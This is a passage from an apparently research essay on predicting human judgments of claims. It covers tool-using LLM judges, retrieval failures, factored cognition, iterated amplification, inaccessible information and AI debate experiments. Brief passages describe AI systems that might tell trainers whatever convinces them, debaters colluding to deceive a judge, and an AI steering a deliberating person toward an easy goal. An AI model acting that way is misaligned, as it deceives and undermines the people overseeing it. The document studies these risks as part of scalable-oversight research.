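on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so a model that is 61% sure a governor cut spending should say so. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model should decline.

Gekhman and colleagues' results show how much the scoring can matter. Their model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they changed the training labels for unknown facts to "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. The model that always answers scores higher on ordinary accuracy, but with a 1-point penalty for each mistake, it scores −14 and the more cautious one scores +14.

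Answering "I don't know" still leaves out information, such as that the governor's claim is somewhat more likely true than false, or that a budget table would settle it. For slow judgments, it would be better for the model to give its full probability distribution and be able to request evidence, with a penalty for each request.

Suppose each request for evidence adds a penalty of 0.05, measured in the same units as squared error. For the governors' claims, reading the budget would reduce the model's expected error by about 0.19, so the model should request it. If 99 of every 100 governors who made the claim had cut spending, the expected error would be 0.008 before reading the budget, so the model should answer without requesting it. Arithmetic alone can remove the error on the whale question, so a request there would add the penalty for no benefit. The penalty should reflect the effort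 needed to get the evidence, since a quick search takes far less than five hours of an expert's time.

Training a model to copy Alice's verdicts wouldn't teach it to make these choices, for the same reason that the copier in the corridor never learns to look. The developers would have to reward good requests directly or include Alice's searches in the training data. The model also needs a good forecast of the spread to judge when a request is worthwhile. If it has put nearly all its probability on 0.95, it will predict that seeing the budget would barely change its forecast, so it won't request the budget.

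## Does giving the model search and other tools close the information gap?

A predictor that can ask for evidence needs some way to get it. Suppose a predictor receives Romney's claim together with a search engine, a page reader and a code interpreter. It might work like this:

1. **Decide whether to search.** A model that has already stored the spending totals can skip to the arithmetic.
2. **Search.** The model writes a query, such as "Massachusetts state spending 2002 2007".
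3. **Read.** It opens some of the results and picks out the two totals.
4. **Check.** It runs a short program, which shows that spending rose by 24%.
5. **Judge, or go back.** If the evidence seems sufficient, the model forecasts Alice's judgment. If not, it searches again.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judges that can use search and other tools with judges that see only the material they are given. Some tool-using judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others decide what to do next based on each result.

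Tools such as search turn some information gaps into reasoning gaps, in which the model has to work out what to look for and when to stop. If the totals are on the web and the model misses them because it wrote a careless query, it lacks a fact that better thinking would have led it to. No query will find totals that exist only in a filing cabinet, so in that case the information gap remains.

### A better prompt did most of the work

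Findeis, Weers and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Apple gave tools to language models that judge which of two answers is better (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025).

For their test of long factual answers, they had a model write two answers to each of 100 questions and then put one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, into one of the answers. The judge should prefer the unaltered answer. Their fact-checking tool splits an answer into separate factual statements, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and checks it with web searches. The model then sees all the results and gives a verdict. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools.

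The researchers tried two ordinary judges, both using GPT-4o. They gave one a short prompt just to pick the better answer. They gave the other a much more detailed prompt that included an instruction to write its own answer for comparison.

| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Short | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Fuller | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Fuller | 38% | 72% |
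| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Short | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Fuller | 88% | 93% |

(The percentages show how often the judge agreed with the correct label. Guessing would give 50%.)

The fuller prompt closed 15 of the 18 points without supplying any facts about the questions, so much of the apparent information gap was a failure to use stored knowledge. Someone who saw only the first row would probably miss this and conclude that GPT-4o lacked the facts and that search supplied them. It isn't very surprising that GPT-4o had the knowledge, since the questions covered subjects like the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which it must have read about many times in training. In a test about this morning's news, it would have had much less stored knowledge for the fuller prompt to draw on.

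The system fell back on the ordinary judge for only about 2% of these pairs, so the 81% and the 80% come from nearly the same procedure. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how well a model does with both the fuller prompt and the search results. In a separate test, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without their step-by-step system, using each of the two prompts. Performance did not notably improve on any dataset, and with the fuller prompt the model often failed to give its verdict in a usable format.

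Tools made the largest difference in programming. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution to a competition problem and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, all the judges did worse than chance, apparently because they liked the style of GPT-4's code. Running the code mostly fixed this. The judges had a reasoning gap by the criterion in the earlier section on simulations, because the problem and the two programs already determined which program worked.

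The mathematics results were mixed. Tools helped on RewardMATH, but on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the fuller prompt without tools did better than every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-level judges were already right over 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

### Judges trained to use tools

GPT-4o was never trained to judge with these tools, and training seems to matter a lot. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, found that letting untrained Qwen3 models run code improved their judgments by less than one point on average, or made them worse. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter version's score from about 66% to 76% on a set of tasks with checkable answers.

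One example, which can be judged from the input alone, asks for a letter in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained model counted without code, found 23 Os in one candidate letter and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong one. The trained model wrote a few lines of code, found 58 and 60, and detected that the letter with 60 wasn't entirely in capitals.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a judge to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts. It chose the better of two long answers 91% of the time, compared with 68% for a judge that trained on the same examples but couldn't search. The researchers created each pair by having a model answer a question with and without a reference document, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. A judge that can find such documents has an advantage on this test, so the 23-point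 difference may be poor evidence of how much search helps on ordinary questions.

Their training experiments are more widely useful. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge stopped searching. When they also rewarded it for choosing suitable tools, even if its verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. The version that worked rewarded tool use only when the verdict was correct.

These gains don't carry over to every test. You et al. compared five tool-using judges with three that only reason, on three standard benchmarks, and the judges with tools did not consistently do better. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the best judge without tools scored 67.7% and the best with them 66.7%. In most such benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two finished answers, so they are a poor test of whether it can find missing evidence.

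Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *AJ-Bench*, a test in which the evidence is often missing. Judges had to decide whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or searching the web. A judge without tools saw only a record of what the agent did, while a judge with tools could open the resulting file. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both false approvals and missed successes, tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77.

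Tools helped GPT-5 mini most on office files. Its score on presentations rose from 45 to 76, since the record of an agent's clicks may not show what the slides look like. It gained only 7 points on difficult web searches, where several stronger models without tools scored about 81 and the best model with tools scored 82. The stronger models may have had the facts stored. They may also have approved nearly every answer, which raises the score on this measure if most of the answers are right.

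Extra reasoning didn't reliably help the judges that had tools. GPT-5 mini did better at medium effort than at low, but slightly worse at high than at medium. Allowing more rounds of interaction with the files and web pages did help, as you would expect if the judges lacked evidence.

### Fact-checking with and without the web

Search clearly helps with recent claims. *CommunityFact* (2026) tested models on claims that mostly came after their training data, and every model without web access scored below the weakest model with it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) covers facts that change over time, such as sports results and company revenues. Search raised accuracy on these by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

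Web search can help surprisingly little with older claims. DeVerna and colleagues also tested models that could search the web, and found only moderate gains in predicting PolitiFact's verdicts, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. Evidently, the models often failed to find or use the articles.

*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) separates finding evidence from using it. The model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged 100 scientific claims under four conditions.

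| Evidence available to the model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45–64% |
| Results of one automatic search | 53% | 44–63% |
| Up to four searches of its own | 62% | 52–71% |
| The relevant abstracts | 86% | 79–92% |

The model could clearly use the right abstracts when it had them. Those abstracts improved its score by 31 points, but its own searches improved it by only about 7, and with 100 claims even that gain could be luck. It also stopped searching early, answering after a single search on 71% of the claims. Without search, it still cited papers for nearly every claim. The papers were real but almost never relevant, so a reader who checked only that they existed would have been falsely reassured.

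In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a forecasting system that retrieved news articles and passed them to language models of the GPT-4 generation. It was less accurate than a crowd of human forecasters, with an average squared error of 0.179 compared with the crowd's 0.149. Those models are long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

Today's agents can forecast some results that no document contains. Tu and colleagues tested agents that could search the web, and most beat chance on unpublished experiments. Retrieval's contribution to forecasts of world events is harder to measure, because tests on past questions often leak the answer. When El Lahib and colleagues removed the leaks, the model they tested barely beat a constant forecast of 50%.

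### Finding a page without using it

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, removed the search step by giving small models, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. On questions the largest model couldn't answer alone, it got only 14.6% right with the passage, and the smallest model got none right. Adding the passage also made the largest model fail 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

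Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using text, not finding it. That is probably partly right, but the passages he gave them may have been less helpful than they sound. He chose them by searching for the answer's exact words in a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. If the answer to a question is "Paris", a passage about a Paris football club would qualify. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in about a quarter of its failures, which would be sensible if the passage was about something else. The scoring was also strict, and counting near-misses as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

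Larger models have a milder form of the problem. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, models that answered sports questions from the short extracts on a search results page gave an out-of-date answer 20% of the time (53 of 262). When they cited a page they had opened, they gave an out-of-date answer in only 1 of 48 attempts. The models chose when to open a page, so part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, but opening the page seems an easy precaution.

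Models can also draw the wrong conclusion from finding nothing. In an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers removed every document supporting the right answer from the search results, and all the models did worse than with no search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, although it could have ignored the useless results and given the answer it already had. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a similar failure in fact-checking, where models tend to reject a claim after a shallow search finds no support for it.

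An empty search is stronger evidence against a claim when the search was more likely to find support if the claim were true. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and false claims never have supporting documents. If a search would find support for 90% of true claims, finding none should lower the probability to 9%. If it would find support for only 20% of them, the probability should fall only to 44%. A model that treats a claim as refuted after one quick search is acting as if the search had been thorough.

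### Evidence that a search engine can't return

Some evidence is out of reach however well a model searches. In *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) found that, on average, fewer than 10% of the websites PolitiFact cited for a claim appeared among Bing's first 50 results.

The researchers also sampled 400 of PolitiFact's sources and found about 41% difficult for a program to read. Many of the obstacles were technical, such as tables, PDFs and pages that need JavaScript, and current agents can handle most of them. Other obstacles remain, since about 3% of the sources were behind a paywall and another 5% weren't accessible at all.

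One claim in the study was that over 300,000 slaveholders fought in the Union army during the American Civil War. No written source seemed to address it directly, so PolitiFact consulted historians. A model could search for the historians' books, but their answer to this particular question existed only in conversation until PolitiFact published its article. A reply to a reporter's phone call, or what one juror says to another, is also unavailable to search until someone publishes it.

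Experts also know things that they never write down. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study noticed things about their patients that may not have been in any record, and the expectations that divided the researchers in *TASTE* were not recorded either. A developer could ask these experts to explain their judgments and give the model their answers, but the experts may not be able to say what they are relying on.

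In all these cases, a model that searches is likely to find nothing, or to find material on a related subject. If it treats either result as evidence against the claim, searching makes its forecast worse.

### A better researcher can be a worse predictor

A tool that helps a model find the truth doesn't necessarily help it predict a person's judgment. In the earlier example, four people each had time to find one document about Romney's claim, and they gave it a 0%, 20%, 50% and 90% chance of being true. A predictor that searches much better than they do might find both the raw and the inflation-adjusted totals, settle on raw dollars as Jacobson did, and forecast that everyone will answer 0%.

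Its average squared error is (0² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.9²)/4, or 0.275. Forecasting their average answer of 40% would give an error of 0.115. The better researcher has more than twice the error because it forecasts what people *should* conclude from evidence that most of them never saw.

Evans and colleagues' "clairvoyant" predictor always had PolitiFact's verdict, as a model with a perfect search tool would. It still predicted the volunteers' judgments worse than a constant forecast of 50% did.

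So a predictor with good tools has to separate what the evidence shows, which it can find with its own searches, from how much of that evidence this person would find and understand. Estimating the latter requires information about the person's searches.

### Training on people's searches

Developers could use the search records from the plan for 1,000 claims to train a model to imitate how people search and judge. For a new claim, the model would generate many queries that people might plausibly type, run them, choose pages as people do, and forecast a verdict for each set of pages. Written as a formula, with e standing for a set of pages,

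P(S | X) = Σ P(e | X) × P(S | X, e)

The first factor in the sum is the chance that a person finds those pages, and the second is the chance that someone who has read them reaches the judgment S.

In Aslett and colleagues' experiment, searches about the "engineered famine" article returned an unreliable site 63% of the time if they included the word "engineered" and never if they didn't. Suppose the model learns from the records that 40% of people would include the word. About 25% of people would then see an unreliable site. If 60% of those people believe the article, and 25% of everyone else does, the model should forecast a 34% chance that Alice will call it true.

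A model that researched the article properly might forecast 5% instead. If 34% of people do call it true, the first forecast has an average squared error of 0.22 and the second has 0.31.

None of the tool-using judges described above learned from people's searches. Their developers rewarded them for reaching the right verdict, which suits a fact-checker but not a model of Alice.

The method can improve the forecast of how judgments are spread, but it doesn't reveal which pages Alice will open, so it doesn't reduce the part of the variance that comes from evidence.

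The records also go out of date. Search engines change their rankings, and someone who now reads an AI-written summary at the top of the results may never open a page. A log records that Alice opened a report but not whether she noticed the footnote about inflation. People may also search more carefully when they know they are being recorded, which would make the model overestimate how carefully everyone else searches.

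Developers would also have to be careful about where they used the imitation. A model that has learned from hurried people to paste headlines into a search box would be a bad research assistant. It would be safer to train one model to research claims and another to forecast what people will find, and to give the second model the first model's conclusion as an input.

How closely the forecaster should copy people's searches depends on whose judgment it has to predict. If it has to predict what Alice would conclude after 20 minutes with a search engine, it must account for her search mistakes. In Christiano's proposal, it predicts the judgment of Hugh, a hypothetical person with hours to spare, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh would make fewer of Alice's mistakes, so a model that searches better than she does should usually predict his judgment more accurately.

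## Can dividing a question among many helpers replace outside research?

Christiano's hypothetical Hugh has hours to think and many assistants, who together can do far more thinking than he could alone. It is less obvious whether enough assistants could make up for having no search engine.

Splitting up mental work in this way is called *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with what a person can do in 15 minutes with a computer, which includes looking up facts. Now suppose the person can hand out up to 100 tasks during that time to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step *amplification*. If every copy can hand out 100 tasks too, the result is a tree of helpers, most of whom know nothing about the overall problem.

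In a 2018 talk, Ought described how real people could divide a question among many helpers. Each helper gets a workspace containing one question. The helper can make notes, answer the question, or pass smaller questions to other people, who see only what those questions contain. A question about a whole book can include a pointer to the book, much like a link. In principle, such a tree of questions can run any algorithm. Ought wanted to know whether people with 15 minutes each could work out which steps to take, especially on problems that normally require months of study.

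In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Christiano took the tree to its limit. He imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The copies have to ask something simpler each time, because if every copy passes on its question unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Christiano thought this process, HCH, was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", although he saw many problems with it.

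A commenter asked what a limited version could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass pointers. The commenter wasn't convinced, since one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. This tree would need 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years.

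### Romney's claim in a tree of helpers

Ought planned to test factored cognition on politicians' statements, among other problems. Suppose Alice is at the top of a tree of helpers and has to judge Romney's claim that he cut state spending.

| Question for a helper | Answer without the internet | Answer with the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Which years should we compare? | About 2002 and 2007, if the helper remembers when Romney was governor | Fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2007 |
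| How much did the state spend in each? | Nobody remembers | $22.47 billion and $27.92 billion |
| How fast does state spending usually grow? | Perhaps 4% or 5% a year, or 22% to 28% over five years | No longer needed |
| Did spending fall after inflation? | Hard to say | Yes, by about 0.3% |
| Does "cut" refer to raw dollars? | A matter of judgment | Still a matter of judgment |

Without the internet, Alice might start with an estimate of 40% and lower it to 20% once her helpers have worked out how state budgets usually change. Another thousand helpers could check the arithmetic and argue about whether a recession makes cuts more likely, but they couldn't find out whether Massachusetts was a typical state.

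If the helpers can use the internet, one finds the totals and another calculates that spending rose by 24%. If Alice then takes "cut" to mean a cut in raw dollars, her answer falls to about 0%.

When helpers divide the research, one might find a total that includes federal money and another a total that excludes it, because neither knows that Alice will compare the two. Somebody has to think to ask whether the figures are comparable. On the other hand, a helper who only has to find a budget total can't let feelings about Romney affect the answer. Similarly, *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* argues that answering each smaller question in a fresh context gives a language model less chance to rely on irrelevant details of the original question.

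### What a sealed tree can't find

A tree is sealed if its members can't get any information from outside. Let K be everything that its members know, and T the answer that comes out at the top. T can depend only on the input, K and chance, so

E[(S − T)²] ≥ E[Var(S|X, K)]

This is the same limit as for a predictor that learned from training material D, with K in place of D. Extra members can do more computation, which may close a reasoning gap, but they lower the limit only if they know something the others don't.

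In HCH, every member is Hugh, so a billion of them know only what one Hugh knows. A tree of different people can know more. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing a certain fact. The chance that at least one person knows it is 63% in a tree of 1,000 people and 99% in a tree of 5,000. If the tree is made of copies of one person, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 however large the tree is.

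A large crowd might well include someone who once worked on the Massachusetts budget. If the helpers are language models instead, K includes whatever they learned in training, perhaps even Jacobson's article. Helpers in a sealed tree can therefore answer many questions that an ordinary person would have to look up.

But for the fact to reach the top, someone has to ask the right member the right question, and the members above have to believe the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied panels of judges who discussed their answers. In panels without much diversity, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when those who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

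Adding more helpers also won't supply a total that is recorded only in a paper file. The obvious solution is to let the helpers consult outside sources, as Ought did by letting its helpers look things up on a computer. An offline library would also work, by adding its contents to K, and it would keep out facts from after the question was written. But a tree with search or a library organises outside research rather than replacing it.

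### A sealed person with unlimited computing power

Sometimes there is a good reason to cut the deliberator off from outside information. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wanted to give a powerful AI a precise goal without first working out what people value.

The proposal discussed in *Formalizing value extrapolation* starts with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain and a hypothetical environment in which that person has an unlimited computer and as much time as they like. They can create company by copying themselves, or by simulating worlds like Earth and bringing people out of them. What they eventually decide determines the AI's goal. The AI doesn't have to run any of this, only to reason about what the person would probably decide.

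Sealing the person in is partly meant to protect them from the AI. If the AI could influence the deliberation, it might steer the person towards a goal that is easy to achieve. One participant in the discussion therefore argued that the deliberation should take no input at all.

The person in the simulation doesn't need to know what is happening in the real world, because the AI can observe that. They mainly have to work out what would be good. Yudkowsky's diamond example divides the work in the same way. Unlimited computing power wouldn't tell the person how much Massachusetts spent, because they could simulate every possible Earth that fits their memories and those Earths would have different budgets. Another participant doubted that anyone could fully specify the goal from inside the simulation, and thought observing the world had to be part of the solution.

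Another objection is that a real AI may lack the computing power to use the definition. Suppose the definition contains only a hash of the brain scans, which is a short code calculated from the data, and an instruction for the unlimited computer to recover the scans by trying every possibility. The definition still picks out the same person, but a real AI could learn practically nothing from it about what that person would want. As with the message encrypted with RSA, this is a pure reasoning gap that no existing computer could close.

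Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

### Training a fast model to copy the tree

If each person in a tree consults two others, the bottom row has about a million people after 20 levels. Ought's talk describes Christiano's way around this, which alternates amplification with distillation:

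1. Alice answers questions with the help of a few people.
2. A fast model learns to predict the answers that this small group gives.
3. Alice answers harder questions, with copies of the model as her helpers.
4. A new model learns to predict those answers, and the process repeats.

Every round uses only a few helpers. If each model is faithful, the model after 20 rounds gives roughly the answers the million-person tree would give. Ought points out that the first distillation steps are much like predicting slow judgments, so they have the same problem with missing evidence.

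If Alice's helpers look up every budget in the example of the eighteen governors, the group answers either 0.95 or 0.05 for each governor. But if the model in step 2 sees only the sentence "I cut state spending", its best forecast is still 0.6, as if nobody had looked anything up. If Alice then asks ten copies of the model about a new governor in step 3, all ten will answer 0.6, and their agreement adds no evidence about whether that governor cut spending.

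Adding the governors' names would let the model memorise these eighteen verdicts, but it wouldn't help with a new governor. Because of the imitation gap, the model may also do worse than 0.6 by copying the group's confidence.

The loss occurs because the distilled model copies the relationship between the tree's questions and answers, not the steps in between. Developers can avoid it by giving the model the documents the helpers found, letting the model search for itself, or letting the helpers search again in every round. In each case, someone or something still has to fetch the budget for each new claim.

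A related limit applies to a version of HCH that people could build, in which a prediction algorithm stands in for the copies of Hugh. Christiano says this system can't be more capable than the algorithm. For the same reason, if neither Hugh nor the algorithm has seen the budgets, Hugh won't learn what is in them no matter how long he consults the algorithm.

### When the model knows more than the people

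Conversely, a model can learn something from its data that nobody in the tree knows. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world where people have machine learning but have never discovered Newtonian mechanics. A model trained on a few hundred days of observations might predict the planets' positions very accurately. People could use its predictions, but it wouldn't give them Newton's laws.

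Christiano (2020) calls this kind of knowledge *inaccessible information*. Roughly, information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check will also report it correctly. Alice's next words are accessible because developers can wait to see what she says, but her thoughts may not be, even if the model relies on a detailed picture of them to predict her words.

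A model trained to give plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would find most convincing. A bigger tree of trainers doesn't necessarily help, because its members still lack the knowledge to tell a true answer from a convincing one. Christiano expected amplification and debate to run into this problem eventually, so he doubted that either would be enough on its own.

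*Imitative generalization* is a proposed method for putting what a model could learn from a large dataset into a form that people can use. The idea is Christiano's, and Beth Barnes later explained it in a simpler form. Her example is a collection of dog photographs labelled by breed. The collection is too large for people to study, and every husky in it is on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photograph mean "husky", and then fail to recognize a husky on grass.

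Instead of training a network directly on the labels, one searches for a set of written instructions, z, that gets the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that people using the instructions would give to the correct label y for photograph x. The sum runs over the whole collection. Nobody could make that many judgments by hand, so models trained to imitate people's judgments do most of the scoring.

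"Look for white pixels" and "look for a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the wolf description far more plausible, so that description is chosen. People then use it to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their labelling.

For a tree of helpers, z would be like a library that summarises more data than anyone could read. If the data were thousands of old state budgets, the helpers might learn from z how often spending falls after a recession. That would remove the part of their information gap that comes from not having read the budgets. They still wouldn't learn what is in a budget missing from the data.

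This is still a research proposal, not a working method. Some of what a network learns may be very hard to put into words, and the instructions could be so long that people would need a tree of helpers to use them. Nobody knows a good way to search through the possible instructions.

### Testing judges who see one step at a time

Ought first had people divide up tasks, but by its October 2019 update it had switched to having them divide up the *evaluation* of an expert's work (Ought, 2019). More than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week between them on these experiments.

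Ought (2020) reported an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with short quotations, or with smaller claims that were each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review then each assessed a single step, and a claim passed only if every step seemed valid.

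| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument in steps, with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs for these results after seeing the data and prioritized rejecting false claims. Three other settings for the step-by-step arguments gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, so the result is fragile.

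Adding quotations to the claim gives judges facts. Only the last row tests whether dividing up an argument helps, and Ought couldn't tell whether judges really did better there than in the row above. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judges need quotations than that dividing the work helps them.

The mistakes came from both kinds of gap. With one of the other settings, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of these cases, they overlooked that the quotations didn't support part of the claim, although they had the information they needed to notice this. In three, the quotations were ambiguous or figurative. For example, one review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made it seem likely that they were at high school. Remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but these were hard to fit into a quotation of about 200 characters.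 A judge could not have worked out from the word "brats" that one of the activists had a college degree, even with more time to think.

Longer arguments also give more chances for error. EleutherAI, a research group, tested language models on nested problems and found that they made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, partly because every step has to be right. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time.

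### Debate with and without a hidden text

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge usually reads the whole debate, whereas each judge in Ought's experiment saw and assessed only one step. Experiments on debate differ in whether the debaters have a text that the judge can't see.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had to answer difficult questions about science fiction stories that they hadn't read and couldn't see. In most of the experiment the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. They had read the story and could quote from it, but on average a round could reveal at most 1.8% of the text. Each extra round took 0.05 off the judge's score, which discouraged judges from prolonging a debate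 when they were no longer learning much from it.

At the start, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they knew almost nothing useful. After the debates, they were right 84% of the time. In *consultancy*, the comparison, the judge talked to one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were right 74% of the time. In 52% of their errors, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. With GPT-4 as the expert, debate did no better than consultancy.

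In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. They note that people who could read the text got 89% of the difficult questions right. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

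These experiments show that two opposing experts can choose useful evidence for a judge who has none, but not how much debate improves the judge's reasoning. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge who answers alone sees less information than one who reads a debate full of quotations, so the comparison is uneven.

When there is no hidden text, the benefit is smaller and less reliable. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, which also had no hidden text, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

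| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People and GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which partly explains the low starting scores. Even so, people who had read a debate were right only 58% of the time.

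Debaters could supply facts as well as reasoning because, although everybody had the same text, they knew far more about the subjects than the people judging them. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is missing a fact that a debater can supply. The models may already have stored many of these facts, which would help explain why they gained less. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which debate without a hidden text helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

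Debate can be useful even when no text is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds a benefit when the judge sees the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. In all such schemes, advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, a risk that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) mentions.

Debate could work well for Romney's claim if the debaters had the budget tables. One would have a reason to quote the raw totals and the other to quote the inflation-adjusted ones, so Alice would see both. Without the tables, they could only argue about how state budgets usually change, and either of them might make up a total. Michael and colleagues dealt with invented evidence by marking verified quotations in yellow, which was possible because their software had the story's text.
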